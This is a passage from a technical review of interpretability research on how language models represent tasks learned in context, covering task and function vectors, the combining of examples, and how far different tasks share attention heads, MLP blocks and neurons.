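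Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and the importance of each task's features falls as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Weighted by how often each task appears, the common task's first four features have values of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, and the rare task's first feature has a value of 0.05. A network with room for four features learns nothing about the rare task, however long it trains, while a network with room for five starts to learn it. Huang and colleagues found the same tendency when they added new tasks to the web text used to train language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks. However, the tasks in Huang and colleagues' simplified setup had no features in common, so a general rule could not have helped with the rare ones.

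Yan and colleagues used training data in which three tasks made up 90% and many minor tasks shared the other 10%. With enough minor tasks, a single transformer learned both solutions. It recognised the three common tasks and retrieved their stored rules, and it worked out unfamiliar tasks from the context.

The two solutions used nearly perpendicular directions of activity, and Yan and colleagues could disable either one separately. In the experiment where each task was a biased die, they measured how much of the benefit of context each intervention destroyed:

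| Disabled directions | Loss of benefit on common tasks | Loss of benefit on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Those for stored tasks | 211% | 12% |
| Those for working out new tasks | 4% | 96% |

A figure above 100% means the transformer did worse than it would have without any context. The results for Markov chains and linear regression were similar. This is good evidence of modules by the definition used here, but the modules separate retrieving from computing, not one task from another. Yan and colleagues saw a similar arrangement of task vectors in pretrained language models but did not test it there by intervention.

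Training on web text may well lead to the same mixture. Common tasks, such as continuing a standard legal notice, appear often enough for a model to store their rules, and storing them helps it predict well from little context. It can't store a rule for every unusual format or invented game, so for those it benefits more from machinery that infers the pattern from the context.

*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that when tasks share structure, models learn the common part first and then learn the distinct parts much faster. For instance, translating into Spanish and into Portuguese may need much of the same knowledge, so a model can store both using far less capacity than two unrelated chains would need. Related tasks are therefore easier to memorise, but they also make shared machinery more useful, and we can't tell from the number of tasks alone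 which effect is larger.

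## Task vectors: how a language model represents the task it has inferred

When Gibson and colleagues' small transformer memorised its Markov chains, a single activation represented the inferred chain. Large language models form similar activations, although they aren't trained on a well-defined list of tasks. Researchers can copy such an activation from one prompt to another, so they can study the inferred task separately from the text that implied it.

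### Extracting a task vector and inserting it

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, worked with prompts that pair inputs with outputs. If the task is to name a country's capital, their procedure goes like this:

1. Give the model a few examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Japan → Tokyo, Kenya → Nairobi, Peru →".
2. At a chosen layer L, copy the residual stream at the last arrow. This copy is the task vector.
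3. Start a new prompt that contains only another country and an arrow, such as "France →".
4. At layer L, overwrite the residual stream at the arrow with the copy. Let the remaining layers run and check whether the model outputs "Paris".

By layer L, the model may already have started to work out the answer for Peru. The second prompt therefore uses a different country, so that only information about the task can help. It also contains no examples, because the later layers could use them to infer the task again.

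Hendel and colleagues tried every layer and found that an intermediate one worked best in each model. They tested 18 tasks with one-token answers, including capitals, antonyms, translations and the next letter of the alphabet, on models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. Inserting the vector kept about 80 to 90% of the models' accuracy with examples, while the same prompts without the vector reached only 10 to 20%.

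Another experiment kept the examples in the prompt and inserted the vector for a different task. When the examples showed picking the last item in a list and the vector was for picking the first, the model picked the first item 78% of the time. When the examples showed the past tense and the vector was for "-ing" forms, it gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. The models therefore relied mainly on the vector, even when the prompt contained examples of another task.

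### Function vectors and the heads that produce them

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that bring this information to the last position. They shuffled the answers in the prompt, giving something like "Japan → Nairobi, Kenya → Tokyo", so that the examples no longer showed a consistent rule. Then they replaced the output of one head with its average output on intact prompts for the task. The effect of a head is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer:

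effect = p(correct | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − p(correct | shuffled prompt).

They repeated this for every head and averaged the effects over many tasks. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, has 448 heads, and Todd and colleagues kept the ten with the largest average effect. The function vector for task t is then

v(t) = Σ (average output of the head on prompts for t), with the sum running over the ten heads.

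Hendel and colleagues' task vector is a copy of the full residual stream at one position, and it overwrites the existing contents where it is inserted. A function vector contains only the contributions of a few attention heads, averaged over many prompts, and researchers add it to the residual stream. The query stays in place, so the model can apply the task to it.

With no examples in the prompt, adding the function vector raised accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the largest Llama 2 model. On 34 further tasks, the two models reached 46% and 74%. These scores include only queries that the model had answered correctly with ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can restore.

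The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', GPT-J almost never continued with the opposite of x, but with the antonym vector it did so 68% of the time. With the English-to-French vector, it continued 'The word "daily" means' with "tous les jours".

The same ten heads supplied the vector for every task, partly because the method selected heads by their average effect across tasks, which is low for a head that is vital for one task but irrelevant to the rest. Even so, ten heads carried enough information to trigger dozens of tasks, which suggests that the model uses largely task-general machinery to assemble the vector. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, used a selection method that needs less computation. They chose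 the heads whose outputs departed most from what their average attention would predict, and the resulting vectors worked about as well.

Function vectors do more than raise the probability of suitable answers, such as city names. Todd and colleagues tested this by converting each vector into scores for the tokens in the vocabulary. For capitals, the highest-scoring tokens were cities, including Moscow and Bangkok. They then built a substitute vector that matched the scores of the top 100 tokens. The substitute reached 58% on capitals, compared with 83% for the original, but only 5% on antonyms, compared with 48%.

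*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) found the same on newer models. Even vectors that produced the right answer more than 90% of the time gave incoherent lists of tokens when converted to tokens. The vectors worked best in early layers. The model still has to compute the answer in the layers after that, and the correct answer became readable from the activations only near the end of the network.

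### How the examples add up

A prompt with ten examples produces one vector, so the model has to combine the examples somehow. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, measured the contribution of each example by preventing the last position from attending to the others. If vᵢ is the function vector the model forms from example i alone, the vector for the whole prompt is approximately

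v ≈ Σ wᵢ vᵢ, with the sum running over examples.

The weights wᵢ depend on an example's place in the prompt and are the same for every prompt in a batch. Even with this restriction, the sum pointed in nearly the same direction as the true vector, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 would mean an identical direction). Replacing the true vector with the sum preserved most of the effect.

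Addition is a sensible way to combine evidence. For an ideal predictor, if the examples are independent once the task is known,

ln p(τ | examples) = ln p(τ) + Σ ln p(example i | τ) + a constant,

so each example adds its own term to the score of every task. In the earlier number example, "2 to 4" adds the same amount to "double" and "add 2", while "3 to 6" settles the matter. The resemblance is loose, because attention weights must add up to 1 and ten clear examples therefore can't make the vector ten times as strong.

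An ideal predictor should also rely mostly on the examples that distinguish between tasks. Wang and colleagues tested this with prompts containing two ambiguous examples for every clear one. The function-vector heads attended more to the clear examples, and this difference grew when the examples could exchange information with earlier ones. The main benefit came from directing attention to the right examples, while changes to the information that the examples carried had less consistent effects.

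### Does the vector survive a change of format?

If the vector represents only the task, rewording the prompt should not change it much. Nadaf tested this on 12 tasks and six models, with eight templates for each task, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =". Nadaf computed each vector as the average activation on prompts with examples minus the average on prompts without them. On the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, moving a vector to a different template reduced accuracy by less than ten percentage points for plurals, antonyms and the past tense, and by about 18 points for translation into Spanish.

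Larger changes of format have a much stronger effect. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for seven relations, such as antonym and cause-to-effect, from three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. Vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open questions and the other from multiple choice. Vectors from the same type of question were very similar even when the relations differed.

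They then inserted antonym vectors into a prompt that gave a few antonym pairs, then a few French translations, and ended with "salty". Without a vector, Llama 3.1 70B most often produced the start of the French word for "salty". A vector from English antonym prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. A vector from French antonym prompts instead raised the probability of the first parts of French words for "sweet", and one from multiple-choice antonym prompts mostly raised the probability of an opening bracket.

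Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors mix the relation with the format. They are right, but this is a defect only if "the task" means the relation alone. The format also helps determine the next token. For example, the token after a multiple-choice question is a bracket, so a vector that left out the format would not be enough to predict the text.

The models also contain information about the relation that depends less on the prompt's format. Opiełka and colleagues looked for heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts used the same relation, and summed their outputs into "concept vectors". All three concept vectors for antonyms made "sweet" more likely, by 35 to 54 points. But concept vectors usually had weaker effects than function vectors from the matching format, and they did almost nothing in prompts without examples. In all four models tested, the five top-ranked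 heads for concept vectors did not overlap with the five for function vectors.

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares prompts that specify a task with an instruction to prompts that specify it with examples. It identifies attention heads whose output, converted to vocabulary scores, contains a word describing the task, and calls them lexical task heads. One such head in Llama 3.1 8B produces "cities" for the prompt "The capital city of Japan is" and "companies" for a question about which company makes a product.

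On average, 73% of a task's lexical task heads were common to instruction prompts and example prompts. The criterion was lenient, since a head qualified if one of its ten highest-scoring tokens described the task in at least 10% of prompts. Yang, Li and colleagues found stronger evidence by copying the outputs of these heads into prompts that didn't specify a task. Outputs from instructions and from examples raised accuracy by similar amounts, but outputs from a related task, such as naming the currency, did not. Depending on the task, the heads accounted for 10% to 90% of performance.

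Similar tasks, such as different kinds of factual recall, shared many lexical task heads, while unrelated tasks often used different ones. The sharing is less consistent than Todd and colleagues' fixed set of ten heads would suggest. However, the lexical heads produce a different kind of signal, and Yang, Li and colleagues selected them separately for each task, which makes specialised heads much easier to find.

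They also found that the strength of this signal helps explain why models fail on some wordings of a task they can do. When asked who produced the Bluesmobile, a model sometimes named the film it appears in, *The Blues Brothers*, instead of the car maker, Dodge. Prompts that led to wrong answers activated fewer lexical task heads and activated them more weakly. Strengthening the heads' outputs corrected some of the failures. A model may therefore have the machinery for a task but receive too weak a signal to use it.

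### How task vectors form in training

Small models trained from scratch show that learning a task from examples doesn't require a compact task vector. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on linear regression, where each prompt has its own coefficients. A three-layer model formed a usable task vector. With that vector inserted and no examples in the prompt, the model's error was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for guessing.

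The vector appeared when the training prompts began with a placeholder token and then alternated inputs and outputs with nothing between them. No usable vector formed when a separator, like the arrow in Hendel and colleagues' prompts, stood between each input and its output. Yang, Lin and colleagues suspect that large language models use the arrow because they have learned what it means, whereas the separator in the synthetic prompts is only filler.

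A model needs enough capacity to form a vector, but more depth can make the vector less distinct. Models with more layers tended to spread the task information across them. In an ordinary eight-layer model, an inserted vector did little better than guessing, although the model still learned well from examples. To force a compact vector to form, Yang, Lin and colleagues included the extraction and insertion procedure in the training loss:

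total loss = error when the model sees examples + error when it has only the inserted vector.

An eight-layer model trained this way did about as well with the vector as with examples, as long as the vector was not in one of the first layers. It also did better on some unusual prompts, such as those where the rule changed partway through. Ordinary next-token training does not include this term, so the model can represent the inferred task in a form that no single inserted vector would reveal.

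*Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) examined when the task vector appears in training. The regression problems had 16 coefficients in four groups of four. Each prompt used one group and set the other 12 coefficients to zero. A model that knows which group is in use needs about four examples to find the coefficients, instead of up to 16.

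Early in training, the activations for all four groups overlapped, and the model treated all 16 coefficients as possible. Then the activations for one group became distinct, and for that group the model began to solve the easier problem with only four possible coefficients. The other three groups separated later, and the model improved on them in the same way. Replacing one group's activations with another's raised the error sharply when the two were distinct but had little effect when they still overlapped.

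Han, Song and colleagues therefore argue that the code for a task and the machinery that uses it develop together. That makes sense under gradient descent because each is of little use without the other, as with the two steps of an induction head. They found a more gradual version of the same pattern in OLMo-7B, a language model with published versions from throughout its training. As it became easier to distinguish tasks using the model's activations, its accuracy when given examples also rose.

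In Llama 3.1 8B, the way the model represented the task often seemed to limit its performance. On six logical operations such as AND and XOR, its average accuracy was 26% with four examples. Fine-tuning only the first ten layers raised this to 90%, while fine-tuning only the last ten raised it to 66%. Fine-tuning the early layers also made it much easier to identify the operation from the model's activations. This probably helped mainly by improving task inference, although the early layers may also have started doing part of the calculation.

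### An argument or an address?

A compact vector could be either an argument, meaning an input to shared machinery, or an address that selects a task-specific part. For the rules "double" and "add 2", an argument would set what a shared adder adds to the number (the number itself or 2), while an address would select either a part that doubles or a part that adds 2. Inserting a different vector changes the answer in both cases, so successful insertion can't show which role the vector plays.

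In Gibson and colleagues' small networks, the task vector was an address in the memorising circuit, where it mainly identified a stored chain. It was an argument in the simplified network trained on very many chains, where it held transition frequencies.

The three-layer regression model also appears to use an argument. Yang, Lin and colleagues drew each set of six coefficients from one of six clusters, centred on (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and so on. Guessing gives an error of 1.2, of which about 0.83 comes from differences between the cluster centres. A vector that only identified the cluster would therefore leave an error of about 0.37. The measured error was about 0.25, so the vector probably carried information about the coefficients themselves. These can take any value, so no finite list of stored rules would cover them. However, the figures are approximate, and the gap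 between 0.37 and 0.25 is not large.

For large language models, the evidence comes from new tasks, combinations of vectors, tasks for which a single vector fails, and the components that use the vector.

### New tasks and combined tasks

A task vector that works as an address can only select something the model has already stored, whereas one that works as an argument could describe a task that never occurred in training. Trying vectors on such a task would be a clean test, but no one can be sure that a task is absent from trillions of tokens of text. The closest available evidence is Nadaf's finding that vectors worked better on tasks the model did better without one, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87. For naming the category a word belongs to, vectors reached 90% in one base model and under 9% in another.

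Nadaf concludes that the vectors redirect abilities the model already has. This fits an address but doesn't rule out an argument, since shared machinery also has to exist before a vector can use it. Nadaf's templates named the task even when they gave no examples, as in "What is the antonym of X?", so the unaided score measures whether the model can follow a familiar request. None of the 12 tasks was new in the sense this test requires.

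Combining vectors is more informative. Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France" and collected vectors for copying the first item, copying the last item, and giving the capital of the first. They combined these to get a vector for the capital of the last:

v(last, capital) = v(last, copy) + v(first, capital) − v(first, copy).

This works if each vector is the sum of a part for choosing an item and a part for what to do with it, because the unwanted parts then cancel. They did the same for other operations on the last item:

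| Operation on the last item | With ten examples | Its own function vector | Combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Capitalise | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Make plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Give the antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| Translate into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

The combined vector did better on capitals than either the examples or the vector extracted for the task itself, but it mostly failed on antonyms and translation. Where combining vectors works, it is evidence against each vector being an address for a whole task, because adding arbitrary addresses shouldn't produce another valid one. In those cases, the choice of item and the operation on it must be at least partly separate. Each could still be a stored part with its own address, so the result supports reusable parts more clearly than it supports the idea that the vectors act as arguments.

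### Tasks that one vector can't carry

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that an inserted task vector acts like a single example made from a weighted combination of the examples in the original prompt. They used this idea to predict which tasks a task vector would fail on.

In a simplified transformer with purely linear attention, a single example with input x₁ and output y₁ leads to the prediction y₁(x₁ · x) for a new input x. This prediction is always a multiple of y₁. If the task must turn x into y and y into x, both outputs must be multiples of y₁, so y = cx for some number c. Applying the rule twice must return x, so c² = 1 and c is 1 or −1. A single vector can therefore copy its input or reverse its sign, but it can't represent any other two-way mapping.

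Dong and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 7B. Vectors for changing letters to upper case or to lower case worked more than 90% of the time. When the task was to switch a letter's case, the model was always right with examples but only 55% of the time with the vector. With the vector, it gave the correct letter but more or less guessed the case. The copying vector worked 98% of the time. For antonyms, which Dong and colleagues liken to a change of sign, the model was right 73% of the time with the vector and 83% with examples.

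The proof covers a much simpler network than a language model, whose later layers aren't linear. The failure may mean that the model has no stored part for switching case, since an address should have been able to select one, and that it compares the query directly with the examples instead. Wang and colleagues' result suggests another explanation. If half of the examples contribute an address for "to upper case" and half an address for "to lower case", their sum points to both and doesn't determine which one the model applies.

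Longer answers expose a different limit. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, compared several ways of replacing the examples in a prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, the results included:

| Task | With eight examples | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a word | 71% | 53% | 64% | 72% |
| Convert to upper case | 100% | 88% | 51% | 100% |
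| Reverse a sequence | 48% | 6% | 6% | 52% |
| Remove duplicates | 38% | 2% | 2% | 28% |

Another model, Qwen3-8B, reached 57% on removing duplicates with a function vector, compared with 77% with examples. So the limit depends on the model as well as the task.

The task operator is Xiong and colleagues' own method. It uses an exact description of what examples do to an attention head:

u = w u′ + b,

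where u is the head's output when it can see the examples and u′ is its output when they are hidden. The number w is the share of attention that remains on the rest of the prompt, and b is what the head brings in from the examples. If 30% of the attention stays on the query, for instance, the head keeps 0.3 of its usual output and adds b. The method averages w and b over prompts and reapplies them at every layer, including while the model writes its answer. Because w multiplies the head's current output, the effect depends on the new input, whereas a function vector adds the same thing every time.

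Where the operator was applied mattered a great deal for some tasks. On Qwen3-4B, applying it only to the fixed wording of the prompt left translation at 67% but reduced reversal from 39% to 8%, because reversal also needed the operator on the tokens of the sequence and the answer. A task like reversal needs information from the examples at many positions, so inserting one vector at one position leaves most of that information out.

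Xiong and colleagues also disabled the operator at one layer and position at a time, and found that only a few places mattered for each task. These places were mostly in the fixed wording for the upper-case task and mostly in the answer for removing duplicates. The researchers describe them as task-specific circuits, which may be true, but a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so two tasks can depend on different positions and still use the same components.

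### Which components use the vector?

The most direct way to tell whether a task vector is an argument or an address is to find the components that respond to it and check whether they are the same for different tasks. Todd and colleagues found that their vectors stopped working when inserted in late layers, where too little of the network remained to act on them. This shows that such components must exist, but not whether different tasks share them.

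For factual questions, Yang, Li and colleagues use the name "retrieval heads" for heads that produce the answer itself, such as "Tokyo". Earlier research found that heads of this kind extract several facts about a subject, so for Japan they may produce "Tokyo", "Japanese" and "kimonos". The paper suggests that the lexical task heads supply the signal that determines which of these facts the model outputs. The retrieval heads would then be shared machinery, and "capital" or "language" would be an input to it. This would explain only factual recall, since forming a plural requires a different kind of operation.

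In the clearest comparison so far, Han, Song and colleagues removed attention heads from small models one at a time and measured how much performance fell on each kind of problem. With the four groups of coefficients, each group seemed to rely on its own heads, even though a single procedure could have handled all four by taking the group as an argument. The task vector in these models therefore seems to select which heads are used.

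A model trained on several families of regression used many of the same heads for ordinary linear regression, sparse linear regression, and a version that passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. The activations for these three families overlapped so much that none had a distinct code. One algorithm can solve all three, so identifying the family first would have been of little use. Shared machinery can therefore exist without any task vector, and a distinct vector for each task may indicate that later parts of the network treat the tasks differently.

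## Whether different tasks use the same circuits

Besides studying task vectors, researchers can look for shared machinery by finding the components that each of two tasks depends on and comparing them. This method requires no assumption about how the model represents the task, but the result depends heavily on what researchers count as components and how they search for them.

### Finding a circuit by swapping activations

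The sensible way to continue "Matthew and Robert had fun. Robert gave a ring to" is "Matthew". If the second sentence starts with "Matthew gave" instead, it is "Robert". Because the two prompts differ in a single word, researchers can find which components affect the choice of name by moving activations from one run to the other, a method called activation patching. Todd and colleagues used a version of it to find the heads behind function vectors. Here, researchers save every component's output on the "Robert gave" prompt, put one saved output at a time into a run on the "Matthew gave" prompt, and keep the components that move the prediction furthest from "Robert" towards "Matthew".

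A head can affect the prediction directly or by changing what later heads do. A refinement called path patching separates these effects by holding later components at their original outputs, except those under study. Researchers can then work backwards from the heads that write the answer to the heads that feed them, and the components they find make up the task's circuit.

Setting a component's output to zero is simpler than replacing it with the output from a similar prompt, but less reliable. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point out that activations are rarely zero in normal use. A zero can therefore disrupt the model even if the component has nothing to do with the task, whereas an output from a similar prompt stays within the normal range.

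### Two tasks with most of their heads in common

The best-known evidence for reuse comes from GPT-2 Medium, a small model by today's standards. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared two tasks that look quite different. One was indirect object identification, the task in the ring example. In the other, Colored Objects, the model is given a list of three objects with their colours and has to name the colour of one.

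In both tasks, early heads detect a repetition and mover heads copy the answer, but the heads in between use the repetition differently. In the ring task, a name occurs twice, and inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from it, so they copy the other name. In Colored Objects, the question repeats an object from the list, and "content gatherer" heads pass this information to the last position, where it directs the mover heads to the matching colour.

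Merullo and colleagues took the most important 2% of heads for each task, which gave 32 distinct heads, and found that 25 of them (78%) belonged to both circuits. The ring task's circuit also had three inhibition heads and one head that lowers the probability of whatever it attends to, while the Colored Objects circuit also had three content gatherers.

GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly, though it always named one of the three listed colours. The three inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the probability-lowering head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

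The rise in accuracy is unsurprising, because the intervention uses knowledge of which colours are wrong. The effect on the mover heads is more informative. They attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the ring circuit, although no one had intervened on them directly. So the inhibition heads affect the mover heads in much the same way in both tasks.

The overlap was much lower for tasks with less in common. One such task was to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a plausible later year. Only 4 of the 18 components in its circuit also belonged to the Colored Objects circuit, and 3 to the ring circuit.

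### Consistency and specificity

Three years later, Li and Subramani (2026) asked in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* whether circuits are consistent and specific. A circuit is consistent if most of the same units matter from one example of a task to the next. It is specific if disabling it harms its own task more than disabling another task's circuit would. A circuit that isn't specific may contain only what the model needs for any task.

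They studied five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, each with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. They used 1,000 examples per task to find the circuits and 200 others to test them.

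Li and Subramani ran everything at two levels of detail. At the coarse level, the units were whole attention heads and whole MLP blocks, between 234 and 1,188 per model. At the fine level, they were single MLP neurons, of which each model has at least 229,376. Swapping so many activations one at a time would take far too long, so they estimated the effect of each swap:

estimated effect = (activation on the altered prompt − activation on the original prompt) × slope,

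where the slope is how fast the log-probability of the correct answer changes with that activation. If a neuron's activation is 3 on the original prompt and 1 on the altered one, and the slope is 0.2, the swap should lower the log-probability by about 0.4. One of the two methods, EAP-IG, averages the slope over several points between the two prompts. The other, RelP, changes the way the slope is calculated so that the estimate comes closer to the effect of a real swap.

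For each example, they kept the 10% of units with the highest scores. A task's circuit then consists of the units that made this cut in at least half of the examples. Two numbers summarise the results:

reuse = the average share of an example's top units that belong to the task's circuit,

specificity gap = accuracy lost on a task when its own circuit is off − average accuracy lost on it when another task's circuit is off.

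| Units | Method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

At the level of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the model used nearly the same units for every example of a task, but disabling another task's circuit, such as the one for science questions, hurt addition about as much as disabling addition's own circuit. At the level of single neurons, few recurred across a task's examples, but disabling those that did hurt that task far more than any other.

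These experiments disabled units by setting them to zero, which is open to Hanna and colleagues' objection. Li and Subramani therefore repeated the experiments, setting each unit to its average activation instead. The gaps for heads and MLP blocks were still small, at 1.6 and 6.9 points, and the gaps for neurons were slightly larger than before.

Some components belonged to one task's circuit but not to another's. For most tasks, even these components weren't specific, since disabling only them damaged other tasks about as much, or more. The exception was addition, where disabling them removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

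The neuron circuits also have an exception, since disabling the one for indirect object identification left accuracy on that task unchanged. Li and Subramani found the same thing in one Gemma model using sparse features, which are learned combinations of activations. They concluded that the features common to all the examples encode the wording of the template, while those that pick out the right name vary with the example. Every task in the neuron study has its own template, so some of the other "task-specific" neurons may also respond to the wording more than to the task. Six tasks are also few for judging how specificity varies with how closely tasks are related. Han, Andreas and colleagues' map of neurons across 46 tasks is better suited to that question.

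### The 17 components that every task used

Of the 700 attention heads and MLP blocks in Llama-3.2-3B, 17 appeared in all six EAP-IG circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks, half of all the MLP blocks in the model. The other three were attention heads, and Li and Subramani measured where each attended when the model was about to answer.

One head, in layer 4, sent 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text. Heads often do this when no other token is relevant to their function, so this one probably does little. A head in layer 9 split its attention between the start marker and the body of the prompt, and attended more than most heads to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions. The third, in layer 15, looks most like shared machinery. It sent 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt, much of it to the tokens that mattered for the task: the digits in addition, the truth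 values in logic, and the names in indirect object identification.

This is consistent with the head retrieving the relevant items whatever the task is. But attention only shows where a head reads from. Li and Subramani did not test how this head uses the information it reads, or what the 14 MLP blocks do.

### Why whole MLP blocks overlap so much

Each MLP block in Llama-3.2-3B has 8,192 neurons, so two tasks could count as sharing a block even if they used entirely different neurons in it. The neuron results suggest this happens often, because the neuron circuits of different tasks barely overlapped, except for those of the two sets of science questions.

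The size of the circuits adds to the problem. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, so the top 10% is 24 components. If all 24 were MLP blocks for each of two tasks, each circuit would leave out only two of the 26 blocks. The circuits would then share at least 22 blocks, and their Jaccard overlap would be at least 22/26, or about 0.85, whatever the tasks were. The actual circuits were close to this. MLP blocks made up more than 90% of the EAP-IG circuits in the Gemma models, and the circuits for logic and for indirect object identification were identical.

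Disabling nearly every MLP block probably also breaks the model on every task. If so, accuracy drops to its minimum whichever circuit is disabled, and the specificity gap has to be close to zero. That can't be the whole explanation, since the smaller sets of exclusive components mostly weren't specific either. But a gap of 0.7 points is still weak evidence that tasks share a way of computing.

### Two search methods, two circuits

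The other main caution is that changing the search method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task in the same model had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

Part of the disagreement comes from the MLP blocks, because RelP selected many more heads than EAP-IG did in the Gemma models. RelP circuits were somewhat task-specific in Gemma, with gaps of about 13 points, but their gaps were close to zero in the Llama and Qwen models. Any single figure for how much machinery two tasks share therefore depends partly on the method. The contrast between large units and single neurons is more reliable because both methods found it.

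### Does a shared head do the same job?

*Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026) examines what shared heads do in each task, using prompts in which only the task changes. Each prompt states whether three links between made-up places are present, for example from A to B, B to C and A to C. A question about either Fact 1 or Fact 2 follows.

They computed a task vector for the difference between the two questions and added it to the activations in an early layer. The prompt still asked about Fact 1, but the models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, answered about Fact 2. In both models, the answer switched on all 512 prompts where the two facts called for different answers. Random changes of the same kind to the activations never altered the answer.

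Mohapatra and Bassett followed two heads in each model through this switch. They changed one fact at a time and measured how much each head's output moved. Fact 2's share of the total response rose by 79 and 97 percentage points in Gemma's two heads, and by 69 and 92 points in Qwen's. The heads' influence on later parts of the network also came to resemble the pattern seen when the prompt actually asks about Fact 2.

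One reading of this result is that the heads are general across tasks and carry whichever fact is needed to answer the question, with the task state determining which fact that is. This is simpler than concluding that the heads have no fixed job. But the two tasks differ only in a single pointer, so the same result for less similar tasks, such as addition and translation, would be much stronger evidence that the heads are general.

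The two heads also had little effect individually. Restoring either one's original output while keeping the early change undid less than 2% of the shift in the answer. The outputs of many heads changed together, so we can learn little about how the model reached its answer by measuring any one of them.

### A common plan with partly different parts

Two studies of related tasks found partial sharing. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined six instructions about form, such as avoiding commas, adding a title or writing in capitals. They compared base models with versions trained further to follow instructions. They copied the weights of one head or neuron, rather than its activations, from the trained version into the base model, and checked whether this moved the base model's internal state towards the task vector for the instruction.

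For all six instructions, neurons in early layers supplied the signal, heads in the middle layers gathered it and passed it on, and later neurons turned it into text. But the highest-ranked heads and neurons overlapped little between instructions. When Sun and colleagues copied the 2,000 early neurons that mattered most for one instruction into the base model, the model usually improved most on that instruction and somewhat on the others.

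They describe this as a common template that each task fills with partly task-specific components. But their method detects what instruction training changed, so the result is only indirect evidence about what next-token training on ordinary text produces. They also chose the six instructions because each had a usable task vector, which may have made the common pattern look more general than it is.

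The core of common parts is larger in a study of contextual entrainment, a model's unwanted tendency to repeat tokens from earlier in the prompt even when they are irrelevant. For example, after "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", a model becomes more likely to answer "Tokyo". Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, note that earlier work had found attention heads behind this tendency and called them largely specific to one relation, such as that between a country and its capital.

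Zheng and Shi searched Llama 3.1 8B for the 80 heads (out of 1,024) whose removal most reduced the habit, once for each of 19 relations and once for all 19 together. A single-relation set shared about 33 heads with the all-relations set, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Of the 80 heads in the all-relations set, 75 were also in at least one single-relation set.

They measured each set's effect as

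recovery = gain in preference for the right answer when the heads are off / loss that the irrelevant fact had caused.

If "Tokyo" lowers the preference for "Beijing" by 4 units and removing the heads restores 3, recovery is 0.75. Removing the all-relations set gave a recovery of 1.46, more than the full loss, while removing heads that the single-relation searches rarely found gave only 0.08. The shared heads therefore account for most of the effect, but not all of it. Sets from searches within one family of relations, such as part and whole, still reached 0.96 after Zheng and Shi excluded every head in the all-relations set. A set also worked best on the relation it came from, and slightly better on relations from the same family than on others.

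The 19 relations all use the same sentence pattern and fail in the same way, so one would expect a common core. Even so, this kind of mixture is hard to reconcile with the earlier description, which suggested a separate circuit for each relation.

### What overlap can establish

Li and Subramani argue that research on reuse, including that of Merullo and colleagues, has treated shared components as a sign that tasks share an algorithm, when every task might need those components whatever algorithm it uses. The criticism is fair for circuits made mostly of MLP blocks. It is weaker against the GPT-2 result, because Merullo and colleagues compared attention heads, found little overlap with an unrelated task, and showed that changing four heads had the downstream effects expected from the shared circuit.

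Heads that copy whatever they attend to are the best candidates for task-general machinery, because they matter for only some tasks and do the same thing in each of those. GPT-2 Medium uses some of the same heads to complete "The capital of France is", although the rest of that circuit is mostly different. The heads that supply function vectors are also candidates. There is no similar evidence so far that the 14 MLP blocks in Llama's list are task-general.

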